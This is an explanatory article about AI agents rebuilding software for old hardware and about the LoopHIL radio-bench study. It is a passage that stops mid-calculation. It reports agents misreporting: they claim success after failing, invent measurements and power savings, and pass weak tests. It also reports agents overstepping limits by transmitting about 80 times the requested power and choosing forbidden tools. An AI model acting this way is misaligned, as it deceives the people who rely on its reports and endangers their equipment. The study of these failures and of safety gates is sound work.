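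Two projects from 2026 used agents to rebuild software for old hardware. Jack Tigar Humphries of the Stellar Development Foundation rebuilt the app that configures Apple's AirPort routers, and Christian Schaller, a director of software engineering at the Linux company Red Hat, got an unsupported film scanner working on Linux. Both projects lacked a specification but had a working copy of the manufacturer's software to compare against.

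### Apple's AirPort protocol

Apple stopped selling AirPort routers eight years ago, and owners configure them through an app called AirPort Utility. In June, *Apple confirms AirPort Utility app is going away soon* (Mendes, 2026) reported that Apple would remove the app from the App Store.

*You Bought It They Bricked It* describes how Humphries built a replacement with Codex. Humphries first asked Codex to reconstruct readable source code from Apple's app. This went badly because even a single button was entangled with a lot of graphics code. The reconstructed code was also hard to connect with anything the router did, so Humphries could not easily test it.

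Humphries then used the running app as the specification, working through its menus by hand while the computer recorded screenshots, a text description of the on-screen controls, and the data packets exchanged with the router. Codex used timestamps to match each action in the app with the packets that followed.

Apple encrypts those packets. Codex attached a debugger to the running app, identified its encryption routines, and captured the keys for each session. The protocol has two versions that set up their keys differently, so Codex had to work out both.

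Codex wrote the new app and replayed each recorded task from a known router configuration. A checking program compared the new app's decrypted packets with those of Apple's app, ignoring differences that had no effect, such as timestamps. When anything else differed, Codex revised its work and tried again. After about 870 replays, every recorded task produced equivalent packets. Humphries also confirmed by hand that changing settings, restarting, resetting, installing firmware and erasing disks worked on real routers.

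Humphries tested the new app on six AirPort models running four different firmware versions. Five of the six use the newer protocol, so the evidence for the older one comes from a single AirPort Express.

### The estimate of four to five days

Humphries estimates that repeating the recovery with the finished method would take four to five days of human work, compared with the months he would expect by hand. Nobody has tested either estimate by repeating the recovery, and the paper does not break down the hours. According to the paper, a person still had to collect recordings, refine the checking program, restore the routers after experiments, and decide what to do after a failure.

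The estimate leaves out the time spent developing the method, including the failed first attempt, and the computing cost of the recovery, which used billions of tokens. It is only a rough guide for another company's router, which would need new recordings and a new checking program.

The estimate for manual work is also uncertain, because there is no complete manual recovery to compare it with. *AirPort Hacking Update*, an account of earlier work on the same routers, mentions "quite a few protocol components" that its author had not fully worked out. Humphries gave Codex the results of an earlier project, which may have saved some time. Even if the true time were three times his estimate, the saving over several months of manual work would still be large.

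Humphries concludes that when a device could work without its vendor's servers, disabling it is increasingly a business choice rather than a technical necessity. He proposes that vendors who end support should provide a way to run the device locally, release what is needed for replacement software, or let owners authorise a new controller.

The AirPort result supports this argument best for devices like the AirPort routers, which work without a cloud service and whose Apple app still ran on an older version of macOS. An owner who understands the whole protocol may still be locked out if the device accepts commands only from someone with the vendor's secret credentials. Humphries makes the same distinction and describes the remaining obstacle in such cases as one of authority.

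### What held the recovery back

Humphries identifies three main limits on the work. One is how much of a device's behaviour the recordings cover. The new app matched the recordings from a Time Capsule, a router with a built-in disk, but failed on the older AirPort Express. That model uses the older protocol and has audio-streaming settings that the Time Capsule lacks. Humphries bought four more routers and made new recordings. He still could not test PPPoE, a login method that some internet providers require, and tried only a small fraction of the possible network settings.

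The final recordings cover 144 configuration fields. Just 20 on/off fields would have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations, and 870 replays could cover less than 0.1% of them. Most settings probably don't affect one another, so nobody needs to test every combination, but without a specification, a tester can't be sure which ones matter.

Another limit is the lack of a reliable way to tell right behaviour from wrong. During the Time Capsule's first set-up, Apple's app sent settings in one batch, while the new app sent them in three separate writes. Codex judged the two methods equivalent, but the router rejected the three writes. Humphries suggests that the router may need to apply the settings together, or that the batch may trigger a change visible only on the device.

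Codex then corrected both the app and the checking program. Until then, more replays would only have produced more false successes, because the checking program accepted the wrong behaviour. The router's refusal made the mistake obvious. If the router had accepted all three writes but ended up with a slightly wrong configuration, the mistake could have lasted much longer.

The third limit is choosing the next experiment. After a failure, someone has to decide whether the agent should revise its program or needs a new recording. When the new app failed on the AirPort Express, rewriting it from the Time Capsule recordings would not have helped, because they didn't include the older protocol. For the three writes, the recordings already showed the correct batch, and Codex only had to follow it. An agent that confuses these situations may spend hours revising a program without the evidence it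 needs.

Humphries proposes that agents choose the experiment that best distinguishes between the competing explanations. For example, sending the three writes to the router a single time showed whether the batch mattered, which comparing the same Time Capsule settings a hundred more times would not have done.

### A film scanner with a different chip

In *Using Artificial Intelligence to reverse engineer hardware*, Schaller (2026) describes buying a Plustek OpticFilm 8200i to scan family negatives he had inherited. He chose it because Linux supported it, but the manufacturer had replaced the scanner's main chip, the GL845, with a GL128 without changing the product's name. Schaller's scanner had the newer chip, which needed a different driver (the software through which an operating system uses a device).

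In 2013, Stef, a volunteer developer for SANE, the usual scanner software on Linux, looked for this chip's full datasheet when someone asked for help with a different scanner. In *Looking to get my Mustek A3 1200S flatbed Scanner with GL128 chip*, Stef reported finding only a product overview, which was useless for writing a driver. Stef added that remote access to the scanner would not be enough, because a tester has to hear and see what it is doing and often has to switch it off and on.

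Schaller's first attempt with Claude made no progress, and he gave up for a few months. Then he read a post by Tom Crider, who had fixed a mouse driver by giving an agent control of a Windows computer. Schaller gave the post to Claude and asked it to help set up something similar. They ran Windows in a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on the Linux one, and connected the real scanner to it.

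Plustek's driver operated the scanner while Linux recorded the USB traffic from outside the virtual machine. Claude could then run the same scan with its own driver, record that traffic with the same tool, and compare the two. The differences gave it likely faults to investigate.

To work out what the messages meant, Claude looked for sequences that repeated with one byte changed, proposed a meaning for that byte, and wrote a test to confirm it. For instance, if two recorded scans differ only in resolution, a byte that changes between them may set the resolution. Schaller says every constant in the new driver can be traced to something recorded.

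Schaller later had Claude turn his scripts into hw-harness, a toolkit that other people can use with their own devices. According to *Red Hat Engineering Director Uses AI to Tackle Linux's Undocumented Driver Problem* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), the toolkit is designed not to examine the manufacturer's driver code. Schaller did not use the published version, so his results are only indirect evidence that it works.

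Within a few hours of starting again, Schaller had a recognisable scan with some quality problems. Several days later he had a nearly perfect driver that could also scan in infrared, which helps software find dust and scratches. He credits the Windows recordings but thinks improvements to Claude Code probably helped too. Both changed between his two attempts, so the results can't show how much each contributed.

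By then, SANE's developers had added support for the same scanner. This frustrated Schaller, but it gave him a second driver to compare with his own. He scanned one negative with both and found the same fine detail at 3,600 dots per inch. At full resolution, his driver took 34.6 seconds and SANE's took 54.4. His also supported infrared dust removal, while SANE's offered more choices of resolution.

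Schaller treats the comparison as a single data point because it comes from one scanner and one frame. The speed difference is hard to interpret because a driver may be faster if it is better written, or if it skips a step such as calibration that matters more on other negatives. Repeating the comparison on very dark and very light film would help show which explanation is right. Schaller expects to switch to SANE's driver once it catches up with his.

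### Faults that show only in images

Schaller next asked Claude to fix the built-in camera on his Lenovo ThinkPad. The camera did not connect over USB, so the toolkit's method of recording and comparing USB traffic did not apply. Linux could already take pictures with the camera, but they were dark, especially at the edges, and had a yellow-green tint.

One cause was a limit on how much the driver could amplify the sensor's signal, which reduced sensitivity by about 1.8 stops. Each stop is a factor of two, so the camera had less than a third of the sensitivity it should have had (1 ÷ 2¹·⁸ ≈ 0.29). The software also didn't correct the lens's natural darkening toward the edges, which left the corners about 2.7 stops darker, at roughly 15% of the proper brightness.

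The tint came partly from mixing two numerical scales. Camera software subtracts a black level, the value that the sensor reports in complete darkness, before it compares colours. Here it subtracted an eight-bit black level from values on the sensor's own, larger scale. Suppose a ten-bit sensor reports 164 for red and 264 for green, and its correct black level is 64. The ratio of red to green should then be:

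(164 − 64) ÷ (264 − 64) = 0.50

On the eight-bit scale the same black level is 16, and using that number by mistake gives:

(164 − 16) ÷ (264 − 16) ≈ 0.60

The software would then correct for too much red. It can do this without crashing or reporting an error, so the fault is easy to miss unless someone looks at a picture.

Schaller connected a USB webcam so that Claude could compare the built-in camera's pictures with the webcam's. After a day's work, average brightness in a low-light test rose from 31.1 to 90.9, and the colour balance moved close to the webcam's, though blue was still about 17% too weak. The webcam's own colours may be wrong, so a photograph of a printed colour chart would be a stricter test.

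*Dragging the Microsoft Surface table from 2008 to 2026 with Claude* describes a similar problem and more thorough tests. Schlarp, who had Claude examine the five PC accessories, owns one of these tables, which detect fingers with five infrared cameras under the screen. Microsoft supplied drivers only for 32-bit Windows. Claude wrote a specification from the old driver and turned it into tests. When Claude ran them on the old driver, 95% passed, and the failures helped correct the specification.

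Claude then spent about five hours overnight writing a new driver, which passed all 227 tests. But when Schlarp looked at the camera images, they were garbled, and after Claude fixed that, they were flipped. Claude could have viewed the images itself but had not done so.

A later review found that 34 of the tests, or 15%, would pass almost regardless of what the driver returned, because they recorded the response without checking it. Running the tests on the old driver could not reveal this, since these 34 would pass there too. One way to find such tests is to break the driver on purpose and see which ones still pass.

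### How to check work without a specification

The manufacturer's software is usually the best reference, but only while it still runs, so an owner who expects an app to disappear should first record it in use, including its error messages and less common settings. Sometimes there are two references. TechRadar's *No driver, no problem* reports that Kuber Mehta, a developer in India, used Claude Code to write a Mac driver for an HP printer that already had official Windows and Linux drivers. An agent in that position could compare those two drivers to see which details they share.

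Some recordings should stay hidden from the agent until the end, which Humphries suggests as a way to detect a program that fits its examples too closely. The new AirPort app matched every recorded task, but Codex had revised it repeatedly until it did. Matching recordings that Codex had never seen would be stronger evidence that Codex had understood the protocol.

Tests on other units and versions are important for the same reason. Schaller's scanner had the same name as the supported model but a different chip, so even careful tests of one would provide little evidence about the other. A wrong reference can mislead an agent, as the mismatched system image did in Pardee's project, so the agent should first read the chip's identity from the device.

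Limiting what the new software does also reduces the number of commands that could do serious harm. Chris (2026), in *Neue Mac-App hält Apples AirPort-Router am Leben*, describes a German repair shop's separate AirPort app, which guides owners through basic steps such as setting the network name and passwords. Humphries's app can also erase disks and install firmware, but an owner who only wants to change a Wi-Fi password doesn't need those functions.

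### Why an untested command may be unsafe

Recordings of normal use rarely show what a device must not do. For example, Apple's app might disable a button until the router is ready for a command. The recordings would then never show the command arriving too early, so an agent would have no evidence of the rule. Its new app could match every recording and still send the command at a dangerous moment, because Apple's app enforced the rule and the router did not.

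The same problem arises with values outside the recorded range. Suppose one byte sets how far a scanner's head moves, and the recordings contain values from 10 to 180. The agent may work out the byte's purpose but not know that 255 would drive the head into the end of its track. The SANE manual for flatbed scanners with related chips tells people testing an unsupported model to keep a hand at the plug and pull it out if the head bumps the end.

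A safer approach is for the agent to start with only commands that read settings, while the owner compares the results with what the manufacturer's app displays. This tests much of the agent's understanding without deliberately changing anything, although some chips clear a value when a program reads it. The agent can then change one setting that is easy to restore, read it back and check its effect on the device. Commands that erase data or install firmware should come last, and the harness should block them until the owner approves.

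The AirPort work shows why even ordinary writes need some protection. Codex left some routers in invalid states, and Humphries had to reset them by hand. Some experiments also made routers on his network broadcast poorly secured Wi-Fi networks. Humphries says that an isolated network and automatic restoration of settings would have made the work safer and cheaper. Schlarp's set-up already had some of this protection. The new driver crashed Windows 31 times, but in a virtual machine that Claude could restart.

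Someone who knows a device's limits can give them to the agent directly. *Octopus Protocol* (2026) describes a home-made camera rail with no public documentation. Its builders wrote a plain-language description of the commands it accepts and the range in which they are safe. The description of a robot arm also covered quirks that recordings from another arm of the same model would not have revealed, including a disabled motor and a joint that needed rests to avoid overheating. In a test with the arm, the system checked that the joints had actually moved instead of relying on the arm's acknowledgment.

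The owner of an old scanner usually has no such list of limits. If the agent has to go beyond the recorded range, it should do so in small steps while someone watches the scanner, ready to unplug it.

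## A radio bench where every claim is measured

Nobody can see whether a radio is transmitting at the right frequency or strength, whereas a scanner's owner can watch its head move and pull the plug if it hits the end of its track. Radio firmware may compile, load and run without an error while the antenna sends nothing, or sends a signal that no receiver can decode. Engineers normally detect these failures with laboratory instruments, so an agent that writes radio firmware usually depends on a person to take the readings.

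In October 2026, Shah, Sara and colleagues at the National University of Singapore published *LoopHIL*, which describes a harness of the same name that lets an agent write firmware, operate several radios and measure the result on a real bench. They compared agents that had the harness with agents that had only the hardware and its ordinary software, and they checked whether each reported success was real.

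### Four tasks for six models

All four tasks involve a carrier, a steady radio wave that contains no information. A transmitter adds information by changing the wave. In on-off keying, one of the simplest methods, the transmitter switches the wave on and off to represent ones and zeros.

Two of the tasks use backscatter, in which a small device called a tag sends data by reflecting another transmitter's radio wave, called the carrier, much as a person might signal with a mirror in the sun. The tag needs very little power because it doesn't generate its own wave. Its reflection is much fainter than the carrier, so the tag also switches the reflection at a steady rate, called the subcarrier. This moves its signal to a nearby frequency where a receiver can pick it out.

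| Task | What the agent has to build | Evidence it has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| T1: carrier | A steady wave at 868 MHz and 0 dBm | A five-second recording, plotted as signal strength over time |
| T2: on-off link | A transmitter that sends packets at 10 kb/s on 915 MHz | 100 decoded packets, their error rate and a plot of the spectrum |
| T3: on-off backscatter | Tag firmware that sends packets at 20 kb/s on a 100 kHz subcarrier | 100 decoded packets, their error rate and a plot of the spectrum |
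| T4: two-tone backscatter | Tag firmware that sends packets at 100 kb/s by switching between subcarriers of 800 and 1,000 kHz | 500 packets received by a commercial chip, its output, their error rate and a plot of the spectrum |

The bench had two general-purpose radios controlled by software, one to transmit and one to receive. A microcontroller served as the tag, and in task T4 a CC1310, a radio chip from Texas Instruments, received the packets. For T4 the agent had to choose how each packet begins and how the receiver detects errors, set the tag's timers, and configure the receiver. The tag and receiver have to agree on these choices, and a single mismatch can mean that no packets arrive.

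*From Intent to Air* (Lei, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in a radio system called RadioMaster. The work is divided into planning the protocol, generating the signal and configuring the hardware, and an error at any stage spoils the final signal.

Shah and colleagues tested three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5) and three OpenAI models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna). They class Haiku and Luna as small models. Each model attempted each task once with the harness and once without it, for a total of 48 runs. No agent could search the web.

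The baseline agents operated the same radios and boards, but had to use the manufacturers' software and code they wrote themselves. The experiment therefore tests how much a harness helps an agent that already has access to the bench. The paper's abstract attributes the improvement to "hardware-in-the-loop", which could wrongly suggest that the baseline agents had no hardware.

### From a locked specification to a final grade

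A run with the harness begins with a specification of the link, which the harness locks before testing starts. An agent that decodes only 80 packets therefore can't lower the target to 80 afterwards.

The agent then works through typed tools, which accept only inputs of a set kind, such as a frequency given as a number. Without them, an agent has to write commands for several manufacturers' programs and can make mistakes in each. LoopHIL describes every device with a profile and a driver, so a researcher can add a radio without changing the agent or the tasks.

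*RF Instrument Agent (RFIA)* (Li and Fan, 2026) restricts the model further. The system controls an instrument that measures how radio components pass and reflect signals. The model only describes the task in a fixed format. Ordinary software then selects a tested procedure, issues the commands, checks each step and stops if a check fails. This suits routine measurements, but LoopHIL's agents needed more freedom because they had to write new firmware for the tag.

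LoopHIL's instruments return measured features, such as signal strength, instead of raw recordings. A few seconds of radio can produce millions of numbers, and an agent given all of them would have to write its own code to analyze them. However, an agent that sees only the features may miss a fault that doesn't affect any of them.

The agent uses these measurements to test its link with a verification ladder, a series of checks in a fixed order. The ladder stops at the first failure and identifies the faulty device. The order matters because later checks depend on earlier ones. If the carrier is missing, for instance, the tag has nothing to reflect and the receiver has nothing to decode. An agent that had only been told that no packets arrived might rewrite working receiver code.

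RadioMaster also checks signals before accepting them, but in an emulator, before the radio transmits. An emulator can safely catch a badly formed signal but is unlikely to reveal a loose antenna, which a bench measurement would show.

Throughout the run, the harness's code limits what the agent can make the radios do. The final grading is separate from the ladder. For T4, the agent has to save the tag's source code, the receiver's output and a file of results, among other things. The published prompt for a later version of T4 lists the pass criteria, which include the correct payload, at least 500 packets and an error rate of no more than 1%. Invented numbers could meet all three, so a grader also has to establish whether the numbers came from the hardware.

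### A receiver stricter than the ladder

Passing the ladder did not guarantee that the CC1310 would accept the packets. Shah and colleagues explain that the commercial receiver tolerates far less timing error than the ladder does.

A rough calculation shows how small the margin may be. The tag's processor runs at 16 MHz by default, and T4 requires 100,000 bits per second, so each bit lasts:

16,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 160 clock ticks

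If the firmware takes one extra tick on every bit, the timing is off by 1 ÷ 160, or about 0.6%. That is almost four times the data-rate tolerance of 1,600 parts per million, or 0.16%, that the CC1310's datasheet gives for a 50 kb/s mode (Texas Instruments, 2015). That mode is slower, so the figure is only a guide to T4, but it suggests how a harmless-looking change to the firmware could stop reception.

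The ladder may be more tolerant because software can analyse a recording afterwards and adjust to the rate it finds, while the CC1310 has to follow the bits as they arrive. Because the ladder was a substitute for the receiver, an agent could pass its checks with a signal the CC1310 could not follow. Similarly, the flashing tool used on Brown's motherboard correctly verified a BIOS that could not start the computer. For T4, the ladder's timing check would have to be at least as strict as the CC1310.

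### Thirteen completed runs without the harness and nineteen with it

The harness raised completion from 54% to 79%, and most of the gain came from the hardest task.

| Task | Completed without the harness | Completed with the harness |
|---|---|---|
| T1: carrier | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| T2: on-off link | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| T3: on-off backscatter | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| T4: two-tone backscatter | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
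| **All tasks** | **13 of 24** | **19 of 24** |

In six cases a model completed a task with the harness but not without it, and the reverse never happened. Four of the six were on T4, where Shah and colleagues attribute the result to the harness's receiver tools, which saved the agent from configuring the CC1310 from scratch. On the other three tasks combined, completions rose only from 12 of 18 without the harness to 14 of 18 with it.

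The four larger models completed all 16 of their runs with the harness, compared with 12 without it. Opus 5.5 completed every task either way. The two small models improved only from one of eight runs to three. The ladder showed them which part was faulty, but they did not reliably act on this and often repeated the same failure.

When a model completed a task both with and without the harness, the median run with the harness took half as long and used half as many output tokens. Most of the time saved was in the model, where the median fell from 199 to 132 seconds, while time spent on the devices hardly changed. Agents with the harness also made fewer errors with the tools and checked their code more often.

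Cost fell much less, by a factor of 1.2, because the model has to process the tool descriptions and the harness's written guidance at every turn. On T4, Opus 5.5 took about two and a half times as long with the harness as without it. It met the requirements early and then spent about 20 more minutes improving the link, which a stopping rule could have prevented. The researchers also tried several agents under a coordinator. On one backscatter task, this cost about 2.3 times as much as a single agent and gave similar results.

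Small models were cheaper even per completed task, at $0.77 compared with $1.70 for the frontier models. But they failed 12 of their 16 runs, and that price doesn't include the time a person would need to find out which reports were false.

### Reports of measurements that never took place

An unsupported claim is a reported success that an independent check of the hardware does not confirm. Shah and colleagues found several kinds. Some agents put the expected answer directly into their results. Others reported a value that no measurement could have produced, or used software to generate data that should have come from the radio.

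Arithmetic can rule out some reported error rates. Each packet in T4 carries 56 bits of payload, so 500 packets contain 28,000 bits. If an agent compares all of them, the smallest possible error rate above zero is one in 28,000, or about 0.004%, so a report of 0.001% must be wrong. A plausible invented value would pass this test, so the grader also needs evidence from the receiver.

Agents can make false reports without inventing data. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), a study of ordinary software work, found many cases in which an agent did part of a job and claimed more. In 56 claims, an agent inferred a working result from an intermediate step or a limited check. One agent said a program would start without hanging, although its test had not used the program's actual services. The equivalent on a radio bench would be to report a working link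 because the firmware had loaded.

Unsupported claims fell from seven without the harness to four with it, and all of them came from Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. This looks like an improvement in honesty, but most of the fall came from having fewer failures to misreport:

| Models | Failed runs without the harness | Of these, with an unsupported claim | Failed runs with the harness | Of these, with an unsupported claim |
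|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two small models | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Four larger models | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With or without the harness, the small models claimed success every time they failed, except when Luna failed the carrier task with the harness. Shah and colleagues conclude that the harness makes the hardware easier to use but doesn't make a model honest.

The larger models made no false claims after failing, but they failed only four times, so this is weak evidence that they rarely make them. If they made a false claim after 30% of their failures, there would still be a 24% chance of seeing none in four (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24).

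A larger study, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), found frequent false reports from models of all sizes. The researchers asked 12 models to review sets of files and used the logs to see which files each agent had opened. About two-thirds of the reviews were incomplete. In 80% of those, the agent either falsely claimed to have read everything or did not mention that the review was incomplete.

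That study also tested two of LoopHIL's models, Luna and the larger Sol. Luna falsely claimed a full review in 56% of its incomplete runs, and Sol did so in 58%. On the radio bench, Sol made no unsupported claims and Luna made four. File reviews differ from radio work in many ways, and an agent can skip a file without getting an error message. Still, the larger models accurately reported only four failures on one bench, which isn't enough for an owner to assume that a larger model's report is reliable.

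Independent checks probably reduce false success as well as detect it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared parts of a benchmark for software agents and found false success in 3% of cases where an independent process could verify the agent's actions, and in 44–52% where none could. The tasks differed too, so the check may not explain the whole gap. The paper also warns against using another language model as the judge, because a confident closing message can lead it to mark unfinished work as complete.

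For a radio, a stronger check is to measure the link again without the agent. The published T4 prompt tells the agent to leave the carrier and the tag running continuously, which would let someone count the tag's packets with a separate receiver after the agent has finished.

### Eighty times the requested power

T1 specified the transmit power in plain numbers, but the agents without the harness did not keep to it. They transmitted up to about 19 decibels (dB) above the requested level. Decibels are a logarithmic scale on which every 10 dB multiplies the power by ten, so the excess was a factor of:

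10^(19 ÷ 10) ≈ 79

The task asked for 0 dBm, or one milliwatt, but the strongest transmission was close to 80 milliwatts. Every run with the harness transmitted at the requested power, because code in the harness enforced the limit.

The agents may not have understood how strong their signals were. Many software-controlled radios take a gain setting, which controls how much the signal is amplified, and the resulting power depends on the radio and the frequency. Lei and colleagues found that models often confuse such settings with absolute power. If that happened here, a more strongly worded instruction would have achieved little, because the agent had already set what it took to be the right power. It would have needed a measurement of the output or a tool that converted the requested power into the correct gain setting.

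Transmitting with too much power can interfere with other people's radios and damage equipment. Texas Instruments lists 10 dBm as the absolute maximum at the CC1310's input. Over the air, only a small part of a transmission reaches the receiver. But if someone connected the transmitter and receiver with a cable to get a cleaner signal, a 19 dBm transmission would be about eight times that limit.

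An agent can also break a rule it has understood. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) gave three models a written list of allowed tools and 200 tasks designed to tempt them into using others. The models chose a forbidden tool in 4% to 37% of the tasks. Haiku 4.5, one of the models in LoopHIL, did so in 11.5%. When software removed the forbidden tools before the model saw them, the rate was zero by design. Violations should be rarer in ordinary work, because the test was deliberately hard and did not let the models decline to choose a tool. But a single violation may be enough to ruin a device.

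An owner also cannot rely on the agent to stop when something looks dangerous. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) gave coding agents control of a robot arm. None of the models they tested, including GPT-6 Astra, declined a task or asked for confirmation before acting, even when the instruction was explicitly harmful.

Other laboratories have built limits into their equipment's software. Wang, Qi and colleagues at Duke University put a filter between an agent and a trapped-ion experiment (*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, 2026). The filter runs each script in a simulation and compares every operation with the limits for that device. It blocks operations outside those limits, and refers operations on devices without listed limits to a person. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a coating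 machine in which the agent's commands pass through the same safety interlocks as commands from the operator's control panel, so nobody has to maintain a second set of rules for the agent.

Such limits protect a device only if the agent has no other route to it. The agent at Duke could normally reach the equipment only through the filter. If a harness limits power in its own radio tool but also gives the agent an unrestricted command line on the same computer, the agent may be able to operate the radio directly.

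A safety limit also protects only against dangers that someone foresaw and wrote into the code. A cap on power wouldn't prevent a transmission on the wrong frequency unless the code also checked the frequency. A safe action may still fail to do the job, so LoopHIL needs both its power limit and its final grading. Similarly, the coating machine's safety layer has no model of the coating process, so its builders judge the finished mirrors separately. Permission systems for flashing apply similar limits to firmware writes.

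Rules in code can be too strict as well as too loose. In Li and Fan's test, a rule that protected the instrument's calibration blocked one of 16 tasks, as intended, but a badly chosen rule would block legitimate work just as reliably.

### A logic analyser and an energy goal

Shah and colleagues repeated the two backscatter tasks with extra instruments. For T3 they added a logic analyser, which records when a chip's pin switches on and off, so the agent could check the tag's output before using a radio. For T4 they added a logic analyser and an energy meter, and asked the agent to reduce the tag's power use once the link worked.

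| Task | Completed without the harness | Completed with the harness |
|---|---|---|
| T3 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| T3 with logic analyser | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| T4 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| T4 with energy goal | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

All six agents used the logic analyser when the harness provided it as a ready-made tool. Without the harness, they had to control it through the manufacturer's software. Only two captured anything that way, and neither small model tried. The captures mostly confirmed that the tag's firmware was correct, but they occasionally revealed a timing fault that would not have shown up in the radio measurements.

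A good measurement can still lead to a wrong diagnosis. One agent without the harness saw that the tag's processor was not running but wrongly blamed the wiring. By contrast, DeCarlo's agent in the light bulb work could reason about the evidence but often didn't receive it.

Adding the energy goal reduced completion with the harness from 83% to 17%. The extra work had to fit into the same time budget, and every change that saved power could shift the tag's timing. In one run, an agent moved packet generation to a circuit that transfers data without the processor. The CC1310 stopped decoding, and the agent had to undo the change.

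However, the agents cut power use by 19% to 96% in five of the six runs where it was measured. In all five, the tag was still sending valid packets at the end. Only three of the 12 runs completed the whole task, so at least two of these five counted as failures. The large savings came from letting the processor sleep between packets and during transmission, and the small ones from removing unnecessary waiting or turning off unused parts of the chip.

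Some agents also reported savings they had not made. In three runs, the agent gave power figures it had never measured, and in another it claimed a reduction when consumption had risen. The grader therefore needs its own power readings from before and after the change, as well as proof that the link still works.

An agent should save the working firmware before optimising it, then test each change with the actual receiver. If time runs short, it can restore the last version that passed. Opus 5.5 made its reduction in small steps and measured each one with the harness, which limits how much work one bad change can spoil.

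### What the 48 runs leave uncertain

Each combination of model, task and condition was run only once, and agents often get different results when they repeat a task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation by running coding agents ten times on each of 500 software problems. One agent solved 34% of the problems on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 53% at least once but only 16% every time.

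LoopHIL's results show signs of the same variation. With the harness, Luna completed the hardest task but failed the easiest. Without it, completions on T4 rose from one to two when the researchers added the energy goal, which should have made the task harder. The extra instruments might have helped, but the difference is only one run.

The overall gain is less likely to be luck. Six pairs of runs had different outcomes, and all six favoured the harness. If the harness made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favour either side, and the chance of all six favouring the harness would be (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. This figure probably overstates the evidence, because runs by the same model on similar tasks aren't fully independent.

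The results are much weaker evidence about any one model on one task. Suppose a model completes a task half the time, with or without the harness. With one run in each condition, there is a one-in-four chance that it will fail without the harness and succeed with it, which would look like an improvement.

Running each combination five times would take 240 runs. Without the harness, the median run time was 286 seconds and the median cost was $0.39, so 240 runs would take about 19 hours and cost about $94. The true figures would be higher because some runs take much longer than the median, but a laboratory that already has the bench could probably afford to repeat the experiment.

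Nearly all the evidence comes from one bench. Shah and colleagues also tried a different microcontroller and a different radio, and report that the tasks worked and the trends were similar. In every case somebody had chosen the equipment and told the agent how it was connected. An owner with an unidentified board in an old appliance would have to identify it and work out its connections before a harness could describe it.

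The LoopHIL researchers also can't tell which part of the harness helped, because they added the tools, instrument features, ladder and written guidance together. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) warns that researchers can't attribute a change in performance to a model unless they keep the harness fixed. The LoopHIL researchers avoided confusing the model's effect with the harness's by giving the same models the same tasks with and without the harness.

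*Skilled AI Agents for Embedded and IoT Systems Development* (2026) gave agents short notes from human experts for work on real boards and found that written guidance alone can make a large difference. On T4, however, the ready-made receiver tools may account for most of the gain. If so, the people who built them had already done part of the agent's job. Giving the baseline agents those tools without the ladder would help to settle this.

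## Agents tested on real microcontroller boards

Experiments on microcontroller boards come closer than LoopHIL did to separating the effect of measurements from the effect of written guidance. *Embedded Arena* (Zhang, Le Metzger and colleagues, 2026) varied how much information from the hardware reached the agent. *Skilled AI Agents for Embedded and IoT Systems Development*, by a team at Duke University, gave the agent no feedback and varied its written notes.

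### Single prompts and human messengers in 2023

An earlier study, *Exploring and Characterizing Large Language Models For Embedded System Development and Debugging* (Englhardt, Li and colleagues, 2023), tested what programs GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 could write from one prompt to read three kinds of sensor. It ran 50 trials for each pairing of model and sensor, or 450 in all.

The test bench held two identical sensors side by side. One ran a person's program and the other ran the model's, and a computer compared the readings. For the motion sensor, a small motor turned both units to three angles, and the readings from the model's program had to be within 10% of the reference at each angle.

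The motion sensor was by far the hardest. GPT-3.5's programs always compiled but never gave valid readings, because every one contained at least one invented register address or setting. GPT-4's programs worked fully in 16% of trials. In another 16%, they read the sensor but converted the numbers wrongly. A program can choose the sensor's measuring range, and the conversion has to match that range. If a program sets a range of ±4 g but converts the readings as though it were ±2 g, every acceleration comes out at half its true value, with no error message.

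Englhardt and colleagues also watched 15 people, from novices to experts, build devices with a model's help. The model could not see the board, so the person had to give it the compiler's errors and describe what the device did. With the researchers' workflow, the success rate for building a wireless environmental sensor rose from 25% to 100%. One participant with no experience with hardware or C/C++ finished in 40 minutes.

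These percentages are imprecise because the study had so few participants, and the researchers call it a pilot in the version published in 2024. The study also can't isolate the effect of feedback, because the participants could use their own judgement. Three of the researchers later worked on *Embedded Arena*, in which instruments and software send the results back to the agent.

### Fitting a model into 442 kilobytes

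*Embedded Arena* tests whether agents can get a trained machine-learning model, such as one that finds objects in photographs, to run on a microcontroller. This job normally takes a specialist weeks. The MAX78000, one of three chips in the study, has room for only 442 KB of the model's learned numbers and supports few of the operations that such models use. The agent can remove layers, store the numbers less precisely or train a smaller replacement, but it has to preserve as much accuracy as possible. In other tasks, the agent has to rewrite firmware so that a chip uses less power or stays cooler.

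Each run lasts up to ten iterations. The agent submits a version, the harness tests it, and the agent uses the result to prepare the next one. Earlier versions stay on disk, so the agent can look up what it has already tried.

Zhang and colleagues tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with three levels of information. At the lowest level, the agent learned only whether its version worked and what score it received. At the middle level, it also had datasheets and manuals chosen by experts. At the highest level, it also received detailed feedback, including memory use, the board's log messages and measurements.

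The paper prints the feedback from the fourth iteration of one attempt to reduce the MAX78000's peak current. The original firmware peaked at 37.19 milliamps (mA), and the limit was 32 mA, about what a 2 cm² solar panel can supply in daylight. The agent's new firmware compiled. The harness then erased the chip, flashed the firmware and powered the board at 3.3 volts for 20 seconds while a meter recorded the current.

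The peak was 21.25 mA, 43% lower than at the start. The average was 6.25 mA, which gives the energy used over the whole recording:

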